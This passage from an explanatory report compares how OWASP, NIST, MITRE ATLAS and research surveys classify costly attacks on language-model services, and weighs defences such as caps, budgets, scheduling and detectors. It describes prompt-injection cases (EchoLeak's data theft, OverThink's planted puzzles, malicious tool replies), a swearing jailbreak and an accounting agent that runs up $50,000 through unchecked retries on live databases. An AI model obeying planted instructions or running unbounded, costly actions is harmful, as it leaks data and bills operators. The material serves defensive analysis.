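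- MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers fewer but more demanding ones, and explicitly includes requests for extremely long outputs, prompts that need complex reasoning, and sponge examples. MITRE warns that these may be harder to detect and block than a flood.
- MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers agents that make needless tool calls or keep delegating tasks to themselves. The attacker may cause this through prompt injection or by poisoning the data a tool returns.

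The last variant separates the means from the effect. ATLAS lists prompt injection and jailbreaking each as its own technique, and an attacker can use prompt injection for cost harvesting or for another purpose. An analyst can therefore record a malicious tool's instructions and the resulting bill as two steps of one attack.

MITRE distinguishes cost harvesting from resource hijacking, in which adversaries use a victim's computing resources for their own purposes. Thieves who resell access through stolen keys are hijacking resources by this definition, because they profit from the computing and the victim's bill is a side effect. A competitor who used the same key to send pointless requests to run up the victim's bill would be cost harvesting. The victim may owe the same amount in both cases, so an operator may not be able to tell from the first day's charges which has happened.

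The boundary with denial of service is less clear. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* covers both floods of requests and inputs that require a lot of useless computation, so the same message could fall under either technique. The two differ mainly in whether the attacker wants to degrade the service or make it expensive to run.

The attacker doesn't fully control whether the attack slows the service or raises its bill. On a fixed set of processors, extra work creates queues. Many cloud services avoid queues by autoscaling (adding computers automatically when demand rises), so the service stays up and the bill grows. MITRE lists both outcomes among the possible effects of cost harvesting. An attacker who hoped to shut down a competitor's help desk might only raise its costs, and the analyst would have to decide whether to classify the attack by its aim or its result.

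ATLAS's reliance on intent also limits what it can cover. A teacher who requests 1,250 riddles for the school year isn't an adversary, so the request is not cost harvesting, even if it costs as much as a saboteur's.

### Five cases compared

The table applies the three frameworks to cases from earlier sections. Where a framework doesn't name a case, the placement is based on the framework's definitions, and others might reasonably place the case differently.

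| Case | OWASP 2026 | NIST | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A saboteur gets 1,250 riddles from the shoe shop's assistant | Unbounded Consumption | Availability, but only if other users lose timely access | Cost Harvesting, through a resource-intensive query |
| A user gets a model to swear against its rules | Prompt Injection | Misuse | Jailbreak |
| EchoLeak sends private data to an outsider | Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Improper Output Handling | Privacy, through indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection, followed by exfiltration |
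| OverThink makes a model solve a planted puzzle | Prompt Injection and Unbounded Consumption | Availability, through indirect prompt injection, if other users lose timely access | Prompt injection, followed by Cost Harvesting |
| The accounting agent runs up $50,000 | Excessive Agency and Unbounded Consumption | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

Only OWASP covers the accounting agent's case, because NIST and MITRE describe attacks and nobody attacked the agent. OWASP lists weaknesses, which an application can have without being attacked. The agent had permission to change live databases and no effective spending limit, and OWASP has an entry for each problem.

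EchoLeak appears under three OWASP headings because several boundaries failed. Improper Output Handling used to fit the case poorly, but Invicti reports that the 2026 entry explicitly covers software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in a model's answer. The employee's browser did this when it tried to load the supposed image. Listing all three weaknesses helps the people who have to fix them, but incident statistics could then count one theft three times.

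With the riddles, the problem is reversed. OWASP and MITRE each have an obvious heading for the saboteur's request. NIST has one only if the server is busy enough for other users to notice the effect, and the sender can't control how busy it is.

### The EU AI Act and bug bounties

Legal and commercial rules classify these cases differently again. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system that scores job applicants' CVs is normally high-risk, while a shoe shop's AI assistant isn't.

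The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, but not denial of service, jailbreaks or prompt injection. A hidden instruction in a CV could still count as an input designed to make the model err, and EchoLeak resembles a confidentiality attack. Nothing on the list corresponds to length abuse.

But the list isn't exhaustive. Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. An attack that made a CV system too slow to use would arguably alter its performance, but one that only doubled its running costs probably wouldn't. The Act separately requires resilience to errors and faults, whether or not there is an attacker, so that requirement could apply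 to a runaway agent inside a high-risk system.

The scope of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, depends on what the company can safely test and fix. When OpenAI launched its programme in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks and denial-of-service attacks. It explained that model safety problems often aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. It later ran dedicated programmes for jailbreaks concerning biological risks. Google's AI programme of October 2025 also excluded jailbreaks but accepted some reports of denial of service against other users.

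A programme may exclude denial of service because testing for it could slow the service for paying customers. The exclusion does not imply that the company considers the attack harmless or permits unpaid testing.

### How the model behaves

In a March 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues classify resource attacks by the text the model generates, regardless of who caused it or how. They check whether the extra text still serves the original task and whether the model is still on course to stop. If both are true, they call the behaviour Overthinking, which includes needless detail and redundant reasoning as well as long chains of thought. If the task or the normal stopping process no longer reliably governs the text, they call it Unbounded Drift.

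The survey puts ThinkTrap under Overthinking and Engorgio under Unbounded Drift, even though both rely on automated search and can produce answers of similar length. Zhang and colleagues say that length alone doesn't determine the category. When an answer starts as relevant elaboration and ends in a loop, they classify it by what mainly keeps it going.

This can help an operator choose a defence. Software that looks for repeated phrases may stop a model that has drifted into a loop, but it wouldn't stop 1,250 different riddles. A length limit can bound both. Zhang and colleagues caution that most remedies for Overthinking were developed to make normal use more efficient and don't specifically defend against attackers.

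The riddles don't fit well under Overthinking, though, because they are the answer the user requested rather than redundant reasoning used to reach it.

OverThink, the attack with planted puzzles, is also hard to classify. The survey groups it with Overthinking, and the model does stop normally. But solving a Sudoku doesn't help answer a question about the first landing on Mars, so the reasoning doesn't serve the original task. Under the survey's wording, that could place the attack in Unbounded Drift. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their categories don't separate every case cleanly and that agents are especially hard to classify, since resource use can build up across tools, stored memory and other agents.

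The scheme also has no category for EchoLeak or a one-word jailbreak, because it is meant to cover excessive generation, which neither attack requires.

### What makes the computation expensive

Gu and colleagues organised their September 2026 survey around the bottleneck, the part of the computation where resource use increases. They separately record the delivery channel, which is how the attacker triggers that increase. One bottleneck is the length of output and reasoning, and another is the network of calls between an agent, its tools and other agents.

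An attacker can suppress the end-of-sequence token through several delivery channels: a prompt, poisoned training examples, or flipped bits in the memory that stores the model's weights. All three lengthen the answer, so the same length limit can contain them. They differ in how long they last and how hard they are to remove. Blocking the sender may end an attack by prompt, but it doesn't fix altered weights, which affect everyone who uses that copy of the model.

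A single channel can also reach several bottlenecks. Gu and colleagues group OverThink's decoys and the malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens* under retrieved or tool content. The decoys lengthen the model's reasoning, while the server also multiplies its calls. Gu and colleagues draw a narrower boundary than MITRE. Their mechanism, intermediate-work amplification, requires an input that looks normal in size and settings but causes much more work inside the system. They exclude floods of requests, oversized inputs and tasks that are naturally hard. A million ordinary questions sent through a stolen key would therefore fall outside the mechanism, but MITRE could classify the same traffic as Excessive Queries if the sender meant to raise the bill.

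They also separate timing side channels from attacks that slow a system down. An attacker who measures response times to learn about a model's internal state threatens confidentiality and may not add any load to the system. OWASP's 2025 entry grouped side-channel attacks with resource exhaustion, so a company that switched between the schemes would count a different number of consumption attacks even if attackers did nothing differently.

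## How to classify a costly request that looks harmless

An operator who wants to use the labels of OWASP, NIST or MITRE first has to find out what happened. The bill alone won't settle it, because a customer's 1,250 riddles, a puzzle planted on a web page and a corrupted accounting record can all add the same amount. These cases differ in six respects, and an incident log should have a separate entry for each:

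1. which property suffered: confidentiality, the model's rules, other users' access or somebody's money
2. how the text or data that caused the work reached the model
3. whether its author had the authority to request that work
4. who paid, and whose requests slowed down
5. how far the cost exceeded that of comparable requests
6. what evidence there is that anyone meant to cause harm

| Case | Harm | Route | Author's authority | Who bore the loss | Cost against normal | Evidence of intent |
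|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles from the shoe shop's assistant | Money | User prompt | To ask about shoes | The shop | High | None |
| Swearing pirate | A broken rule | User prompt | None to lift the rule | Nobody, financially | Normal | Some, from the role-play |
| EchoLeak | Confidentiality | Email | None | The organisation that owned the data | Normal | Strong |
| OverThink | Money | Web page or file | None | Whoever paid for the tokens | Up to 46× | Depends on the planted text |
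| Malicious tool | Money, sometimes access | Tool replies | None to order filler | The agent's operator | Up to 658× | Strong |
| Stolen key | Money | Stolen account | None | The account holder | Normal for each request | Strong, once the theft is clear |
| Accounting agent | Money and live transactions | Corrupted record | Nobody asked for the retries | The company | Very high for one record | None |

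No single column is enough to classify the cases. EchoLeak and the stolen key would both pass a check on the cost of each request. EchoLeak and OverThink are alike in route and authority but differ in what the victim lost. There is no evidence of intent behind the riddles or the accounting agent, but a cap on answer length helps only with the riddles.

### Why intent comes last

An operator can usually fill in the first five entries from logs, contracts and price lists, but the sixth often involves guesswork. According to Feiglin and colleagues, the same kinds of prompt can come from students misusing a chatbot for homework, curious people testing its limits and people trying to run up costs.

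Starting with intent also wastes time. A customer's requests keep running while an investigator tries to work out whether the customer is malicious, and a limit would stop those requests either way. Gu and colleagues add that a detector makes mistakes, and an attacker can search for inputs that exploit them. A cap applies regardless of the sender's intent, so an attacker can't evade it by appearing honest. Its errors fall on honest requests that exceed the limit, and the operator controls how many there are by choosing the threshold.

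Intent matters for some decisions, such as whether to suspend an account, call the police or record one of MITRE's techniques, which by definition involve an adversary. For these decisions, a user's behaviour is better evidence of intent than the wording of a request. For example, a teacher doesn't need 20 copies of the same quiz, and few honest customers would open 50 accounts in one afternoon to request it.

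### Calculating the amplification factor

The fifth entry is the amplification factor, for which Gu and colleagues use the median as the typical cost:

amplification factor = cost of the suspect request ÷ median cost of matched normal requests

Cost can be measured in tokens, seconds, energy or money, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same measure. The median is a better baseline than the average because a few very long answers can distort the average. For example, if five normal answers have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 9,000 tokens, their median is 300 and their average is 2,000. A suspect answer of 6,000 tokens is then 20 times the median but only 3 times the average.

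The normal requests should run on the same model with the same settings, hardware and load, and they should involve the same kind of task and a similar normal length. Besides the warning against matching on the length of the attacked answer, Gu and colleagues give several rules for a fair baseline:

- If an attacker altered a document, the right comparison is the same question with the clean document.
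- Timing one prompt 20 times measures the noise in the equipment. It doesn't provide 20 examples of an attack.
- The researcher should choose the baseline before seeing the results.
- If the normal cost is zero, there is no meaningful ratio, and if it is tiny, the ratio can be huge when the harm is small. The absolute increase should then appear beside it.

A large factor for one part of a system can also shrink in the total. If a part normally accounts for a share *f* of the total and its cost rises by a factor *A*, then:

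overall factor = 1 + *f* × (*A* − 1)

Gu and colleagues use this calculation for the total time of consecutive stages, but it also works for costs that add up. If writing the answer normally makes up 20% of the cost of an agent's job and becomes ten times as expensive, the whole job costs 2.8 times as much.

An attack that adds relatively little demand can still cause long delays for other users. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on an image-recognition service that doubled the demand on its cloud servers. The servers were already close to capacity, and the time within which 99% of legitimate requests finished rose by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8. Delay to other users, the fourth entry in the log, therefore needs to be measured separately.

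### One attack with five different ratios

In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short, natural-looking puzzles that make other models reason for a very long time. They tested the puzzles on ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. In the version with the shortest prompts, the puzzles averaged 60 tokens and the models' responses averaged 17,096. The abstract gives an amplification ratio of 286.7, which is the length of the output relative to the attacker's prompt.

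The same 17,096 tokens give very different ratios with other denominators:

| Compared with | Tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's prompt | 60 | 287 |
| Answers to short factual questions | 1,158 | 15 |
| Average of the two everyday sets | 2,713 | 6.3 |
| Answers to everyday reasoning questions | 4,268 | 4.0 |
| Answers to competition maths problems | 11,926 | 1.4 |

Gu and colleagues point out that the first ratio isn't an amplification factor in their sense, because it doesn't compare the attack with a normal request. Ordinary competition problems, which aren't attacks, score 97 on the same measure. The measure can also rank attacks in the wrong order. A version with 181-token prompts produced longer answers, averaging 18,759 tokens, but its ratio was only 104. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, the longer prompt adds about a tenth of a cent to the cost, and the longer answer adds nearly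 7 cents.

Liu and colleagues also compare their attack with everyday questions and report that it generates 6 to 7 times as many tokens. That factor depends on their decision to give equal weight to a set of 100 factual questions and a set of 10 reasoning questions. If every question counted equally, the factor for the 60-token puzzles would be about 12. These figures are also averages, and medians might give different results.

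The increase in tokens also depends on the model. GPT-5 used 4.4 times as many tokens on the short puzzles as on competition maths, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used twice as many. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, used only 3% more. A tutoring service for maths olympiads might hardly notice these puzzles in its average bill, whereas a service that answers short factual questions would see answers about 15 times as long as usual.

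### Is an open request for 1,200 questions amplification?

One of the benchmark prompts written for Feiglin and colleagues asks for 1,200 trivia questions about space exploration in a single response. It does not fit neatly into what Gu and colleagues call intermediate-work amplification, which excludes naturally hard tasks. The prompt is short, but it openly specifies the amount of work, so any reader would expect a long answer.

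For the quiz, the closest match is another request for 1,200 questions, which gives a factor of about 1. The puzzle planted in OverThink had nothing to do with the user's short question about Mars, so the natural baseline is the same question with the clean article, without the puzzle, which gives a factor of 28.

But if we compare a request only with near-copies of itself, no request can count as excessive. The shoe shop has no other requests for 1,200 questions, because nobody needs them to buy shoes. The comparable requests are therefore the ones its assistant exists to answer.

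An operator can avoid this problem by calculating two amplification factors, one comparing the request with normal work on the same task and the other comparing it with the service's usual traffic. If the first is high, something is making the model do more work than the task needs, such as a planted puzzle, an optimised string or a fault. If only the second is high, the task itself is large, and the operator has to decide whether the service should do it and who should pay. The quiz is resource amplification for the shop because its assistant does far more work than it would for a normal customer, although it isn't amplification in the narrow sense.

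### The same request in three services

If each of the 1,200 questions takes 25 tokens including its answer, the full quiz is 30,000 tokens long and costs $1.20 at $40 per million output tokens. The typical answer lengths below are assumptions, although 300 tokens is close to the average Feiglin and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet on ordinary prompts.

| | Pay-per-token interface | Free support chatbot | Paid writing tool |
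|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | 1,000 tokens, $0.04 | 300 tokens, $0.012 | 3,000 tokens, $0.12 |
| Full quiz | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Factor against usual traffic | 30 | 100 | 10 |
| Who pays | The developer who sends it | The shop | The tool's operator, out of a $20 monthly fee |
| Authority to request it | Yes | Not at the shop's expense | Yes |
| Classification | Ordinary paid use | Output-length abuse | Heavy but legitimate use |
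| Sensible response | Charge for it | Decline, with a low cap as backup | Deliver it within a monthly allowance |

The developer on the pay-per-token interface has done nothing wrong, even though their request has a factor of 30. They may be building a quiz app, and the provider earns $1.20. The classification changes if the request came through a stolen key, but the evidence would be in the account's login records rather than in the quiz.

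For the support chatbot, the label describes the effect on the shop and doesn't imply that the customer did anything wrong. One quiz costs about $1.20, but ten thousand cost $12,000, which is denial of wallet. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, each request would cost at most 4 cents and ten thousand would cost at most $400. The customer would still get about 40 questions. If the request also overrode the shop's instructions, the log should record a direct prompt injection too.

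The writing tool's operator has promised subscribers long texts. One quiz costs the operator 6% of the monthly fee, so a subscriber who requests 17 in a month pushes the cost above the $20 fee. That subscriber is unprofitable, and an allowance deals with the problem. If 30 accounts requested the same quiz at the same minute every night, the operator would have reason to suspect an attack or a shared subscription, although a badly written program could also be the cause.

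Liu and colleagues design their attack around flat-fee services for the same reason, and assume the attacker can buy several subscriptions to get around each account's limit.

### Where a limit takes effect

A limit protects only the work that comes after it, or that it can stop. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with the object-recognition software in self-driving cars, which proposes many candidate objects and then filters out duplicates. Limiting the filter's output to ten objects reduced the final count under four attacks from 152–300 to 6–8. But the filter still had to examine every candidate, so the lower count doesn't prove that it did less work.

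Limiting what enters a processing step can reduce the work it does. A defence called TrackShield limits how many objects enter the step that follows them from one video frame to the next. Under attack, this cut the step's time from 140 milliseconds to 13. In another test, the limit hardly helped because an earlier, unprotected step took up nearly all of the time.

A cap on output tokens limits both the length of a language model's response and the computation used to write it, because each token requires one more step. It doesn't limit the computation used to read the input. If an assistant reads 50 web pages to write a 200-token summary, a lower cap on the summary saves almost no computation, and the operator needs to limit the number of pages instead. An agent also needs a budget for the whole task.

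Liu and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much a cap helps. One request in ten was an attack, and the others were short factual questions.

| Cap on each response | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, under attack | Computing time used by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 9.65 | 6.90 | 27.4% |
| 8K tokens | 8.69 | 5.73 | 43.0% |
| 16K tokens | 7.89 | 4.36 | 57.2% |
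| 32K tokens | 8.52 | 4.28 | 64.3% |

The lowest cap prevented much of the damage, but the models' answers to honest competition maths problems averaged nearly 12,000 tokens, so a 4K cap would cut off many of them. The simulated server also handled only one request at a time, without the continuous batching that protects other users on real servers. And because the attacks replaced honest requests, the number of honest requests would have fallen by a tenth even if the attacks had used little compute.

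Gu and colleagues note that the model may exceed the requested length, so an instruction to be brief, such as the conciseness reminder, does not enforce a limit. Only software that stops the generation can guarantee a maximum.

### Budgets and priorities for each user

A budget for each user works badly against an attacker with many identities, and the obvious remedy can block legitimate users who aren't signed in. Gu and colleagues describe a defence for the image-recognition service that gave every source a budget and gave signed-in customers priority. When an attacker used many false identities, the operator could add one limit shared by everybody who wasn't signed in. This cut the time within which 99% of legitimate requests finished from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but the service then rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from people who weren't signed in, up from 2.8%.

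A gentler method is to make users who consume excessive resources wait longer. The framework in *PD3F* (2025) measures each request's running time, processor use and output length, and compares them with the averages for normal requests. It also checks whether the pattern of resource use resembles normal traffic. Each user has a reputation score, which rises after requests that use few resources and falls sharply after requests that fail both checks. The framework serves users with higher scores first.

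The score also sets a soft cap on the length of the next answers the user receives. A user with a full score can get answers of the maximum length, while the cap for a user with a very poor score falls to about twice the length of an average normal answer. Once an answer passes the cap, the software makes the end-of-sequence token increasingly likely, so the answer tends to end early instead of being cut off mid-sentence.

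Under attack, this scheduling method served up to five times as many honest requests per second as taking requests in order of arrival, and it roughly halved the total processing time. Without an attack, four of the six models served more honest requests than before and one served slightly fewer, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 0.63 requests per second to 0.38. This 40% loss is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the three scheduling methods as comparable.

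The legitimate requests in these tests were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs. None resembled a novel chapter or a 1,200-question quiz, so the tests can't show what happens to legitimate long work. A novelist whose chapters run to ten times the average would probably lose reputation with each one and then get shorter chapters. A new account starts with a full reputation score, so its first long answer isn't shortened, and an attacker with a supply of new accounts can keep getting full-length answers by switching between them.

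### Predicting the length of an answer

If a server knew how long each answer would take, it could run the short ones first. Suppose a 60-second request and a one-second request are both waiting, and the long one arrived first. In order of arrival, they finish after 60 and 61 seconds. If the server runs the short one first, it finishes a minute sooner and the long one finishes only a second later. But if short requests keep arriving, the long one may wait for a very long time unless the server limits how long a request can wait.

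Some predictors are small separate models that read the prompt, and others use the main model's internal numbers. *OUTLETS* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes its predictions from a helper that many servers already run to draft a few tokens ahead of the main model. On a fully loaded system, the 99th-percentile completion time for short requests fell by 34.8%.

A harmless-looking request is hard to classify because the same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) found large variation across chat, programming and reasoning tasks whenever the model picked its tokens partly at random. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) describes the distribution of lengths as heavy-tailed, which means extremely long answers are more common than a bell curve would suggest. According to the same paper, length predictions are useful because many servers reserve memory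 for the longest possible answer, and most of that memory goes unused.

A scheduler can allow for uncertain output lengths by predicting a range. The method in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) gives lower priority to requests that have a substantial chance of running very long. Compared with the best alternative tested, it cut the waiting time per token by a factor of 2.31 for a chatbot and processed 1.42 times as many requests when generating data in bulk.

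Attackers can also use length predictions. Liu and colleagues trained their puzzle-writing model with a length predictor, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds per prompt, while running the target model took up to three minutes. Given two new prompts, the predictor correctly identified the one that would produce the longer answer about 71% of the time. That was accurate enough to guide an automated search over many prompts, but an operator who used it to refuse individual requests would make many mistakes. The researchers also excluded answers that reached the token limit, so the test provides little evidence about the longest ones. *Jumping the Line* (2026) examines how attackers can exploit schedulers that rely on length predictions.

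The quiz is an easy case because its prompt states the number of questions. Before the model generates anything, an operator can estimate the output length without a special model by multiplying 1,200 questions by 25 tokens each.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests and 0.1% of them are abusive. Suppose also that its detector catches 95% of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones.

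| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,000 | 950 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,930 |

Only 4.5% of the alarms are correct. If the service blocked every flagged request and each abusive one would have cost $1.20, it would save $1,140 and refuse 19,980 honest requests. It would save less than 6 cents for each honest request refused. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest request in a thousand.

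The share of abusive requests matters as much as the quality of the detector. If 10% of requests were abusive, 84% of the same detector's alarms would be right. Published results are therefore easy to misread. *PD3F* reports an average false prediction rate of about 1%, but this is the share of alarms that were wrong, not the share of honest requests flagged. In one set of its load tests, between 9% and 40% of users were attackers. With far fewer attackers, a much larger share of the PD3F detector's alarms would be false.

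Real detectors can do much worse than the one in the example. Liu and colleagues combined a perplexity filter with a language model that judged both the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the answer. Together they flagged 1.6% of the attacks and 1.1% of the answers to honest competition maths problems. The honest set was small, so the 1.1% is probably a single answer, but a detector that flags attacks and honest requests at nearly the same rate can't justify blocking anyone.

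### When to price, throttle, ask, shorten or block

Pricing works for requests when the sender is authorized to make them and can pay, as with the developer's quiz or the novelist's chapters. The provider can charge by the token or sell a larger allowance, and nobody has to explain why they want 1,200 questions. Pricing doesn't help when somebody else gets the bill, as with the shop or a stolen key.

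Throttling, or slowing a user down, makes sense when the main harm is to other users and the server is short of capacity. Long jobs can wait until the queue is shorter, and an honest user flagged by mistake gets a late answer instead of none. The operator should lift the restriction when the server is idle, because delaying a long answer then helps nobody. Throttling is a weak defence against a large bill, since 10,000 quizzes cost the same whether they take an hour or a week.

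Asking the user to confirm works when the operator can estimate a high cost in advance but the request may be genuine. The writing tool could tell the subscriber that the quiz will use 6% of the month's allowance and ask whether to continue. A teacher can answer in a second, but the question mainly prevents accidents, because a saboteur can also say yes. If an agent is running overnight, there may be nobody there to reply.

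Shortening the answer is a good compromise when part of it is useful by itself. The first 50 questions of a long quiz are still usable, and the user can ask for more. The first third of a program or a mathematical proof may be worthless, and stopping a model during its hidden reasoning can leave the customer with a bill and no answer. The service should tell the user when an answer is incomplete, because they may otherwise mistake a partial list for a full one.

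The operator should decide what to block based on the authority and evidence in the log, since any of these people could cause a high cost. The shop can decline quizzes from everyone, without judging any customer, because quizzes are outside its assistant's job. A stolen key justifies blocking that key at once. If a document contains a planted puzzle, the operator should block the document and run the user's question again.
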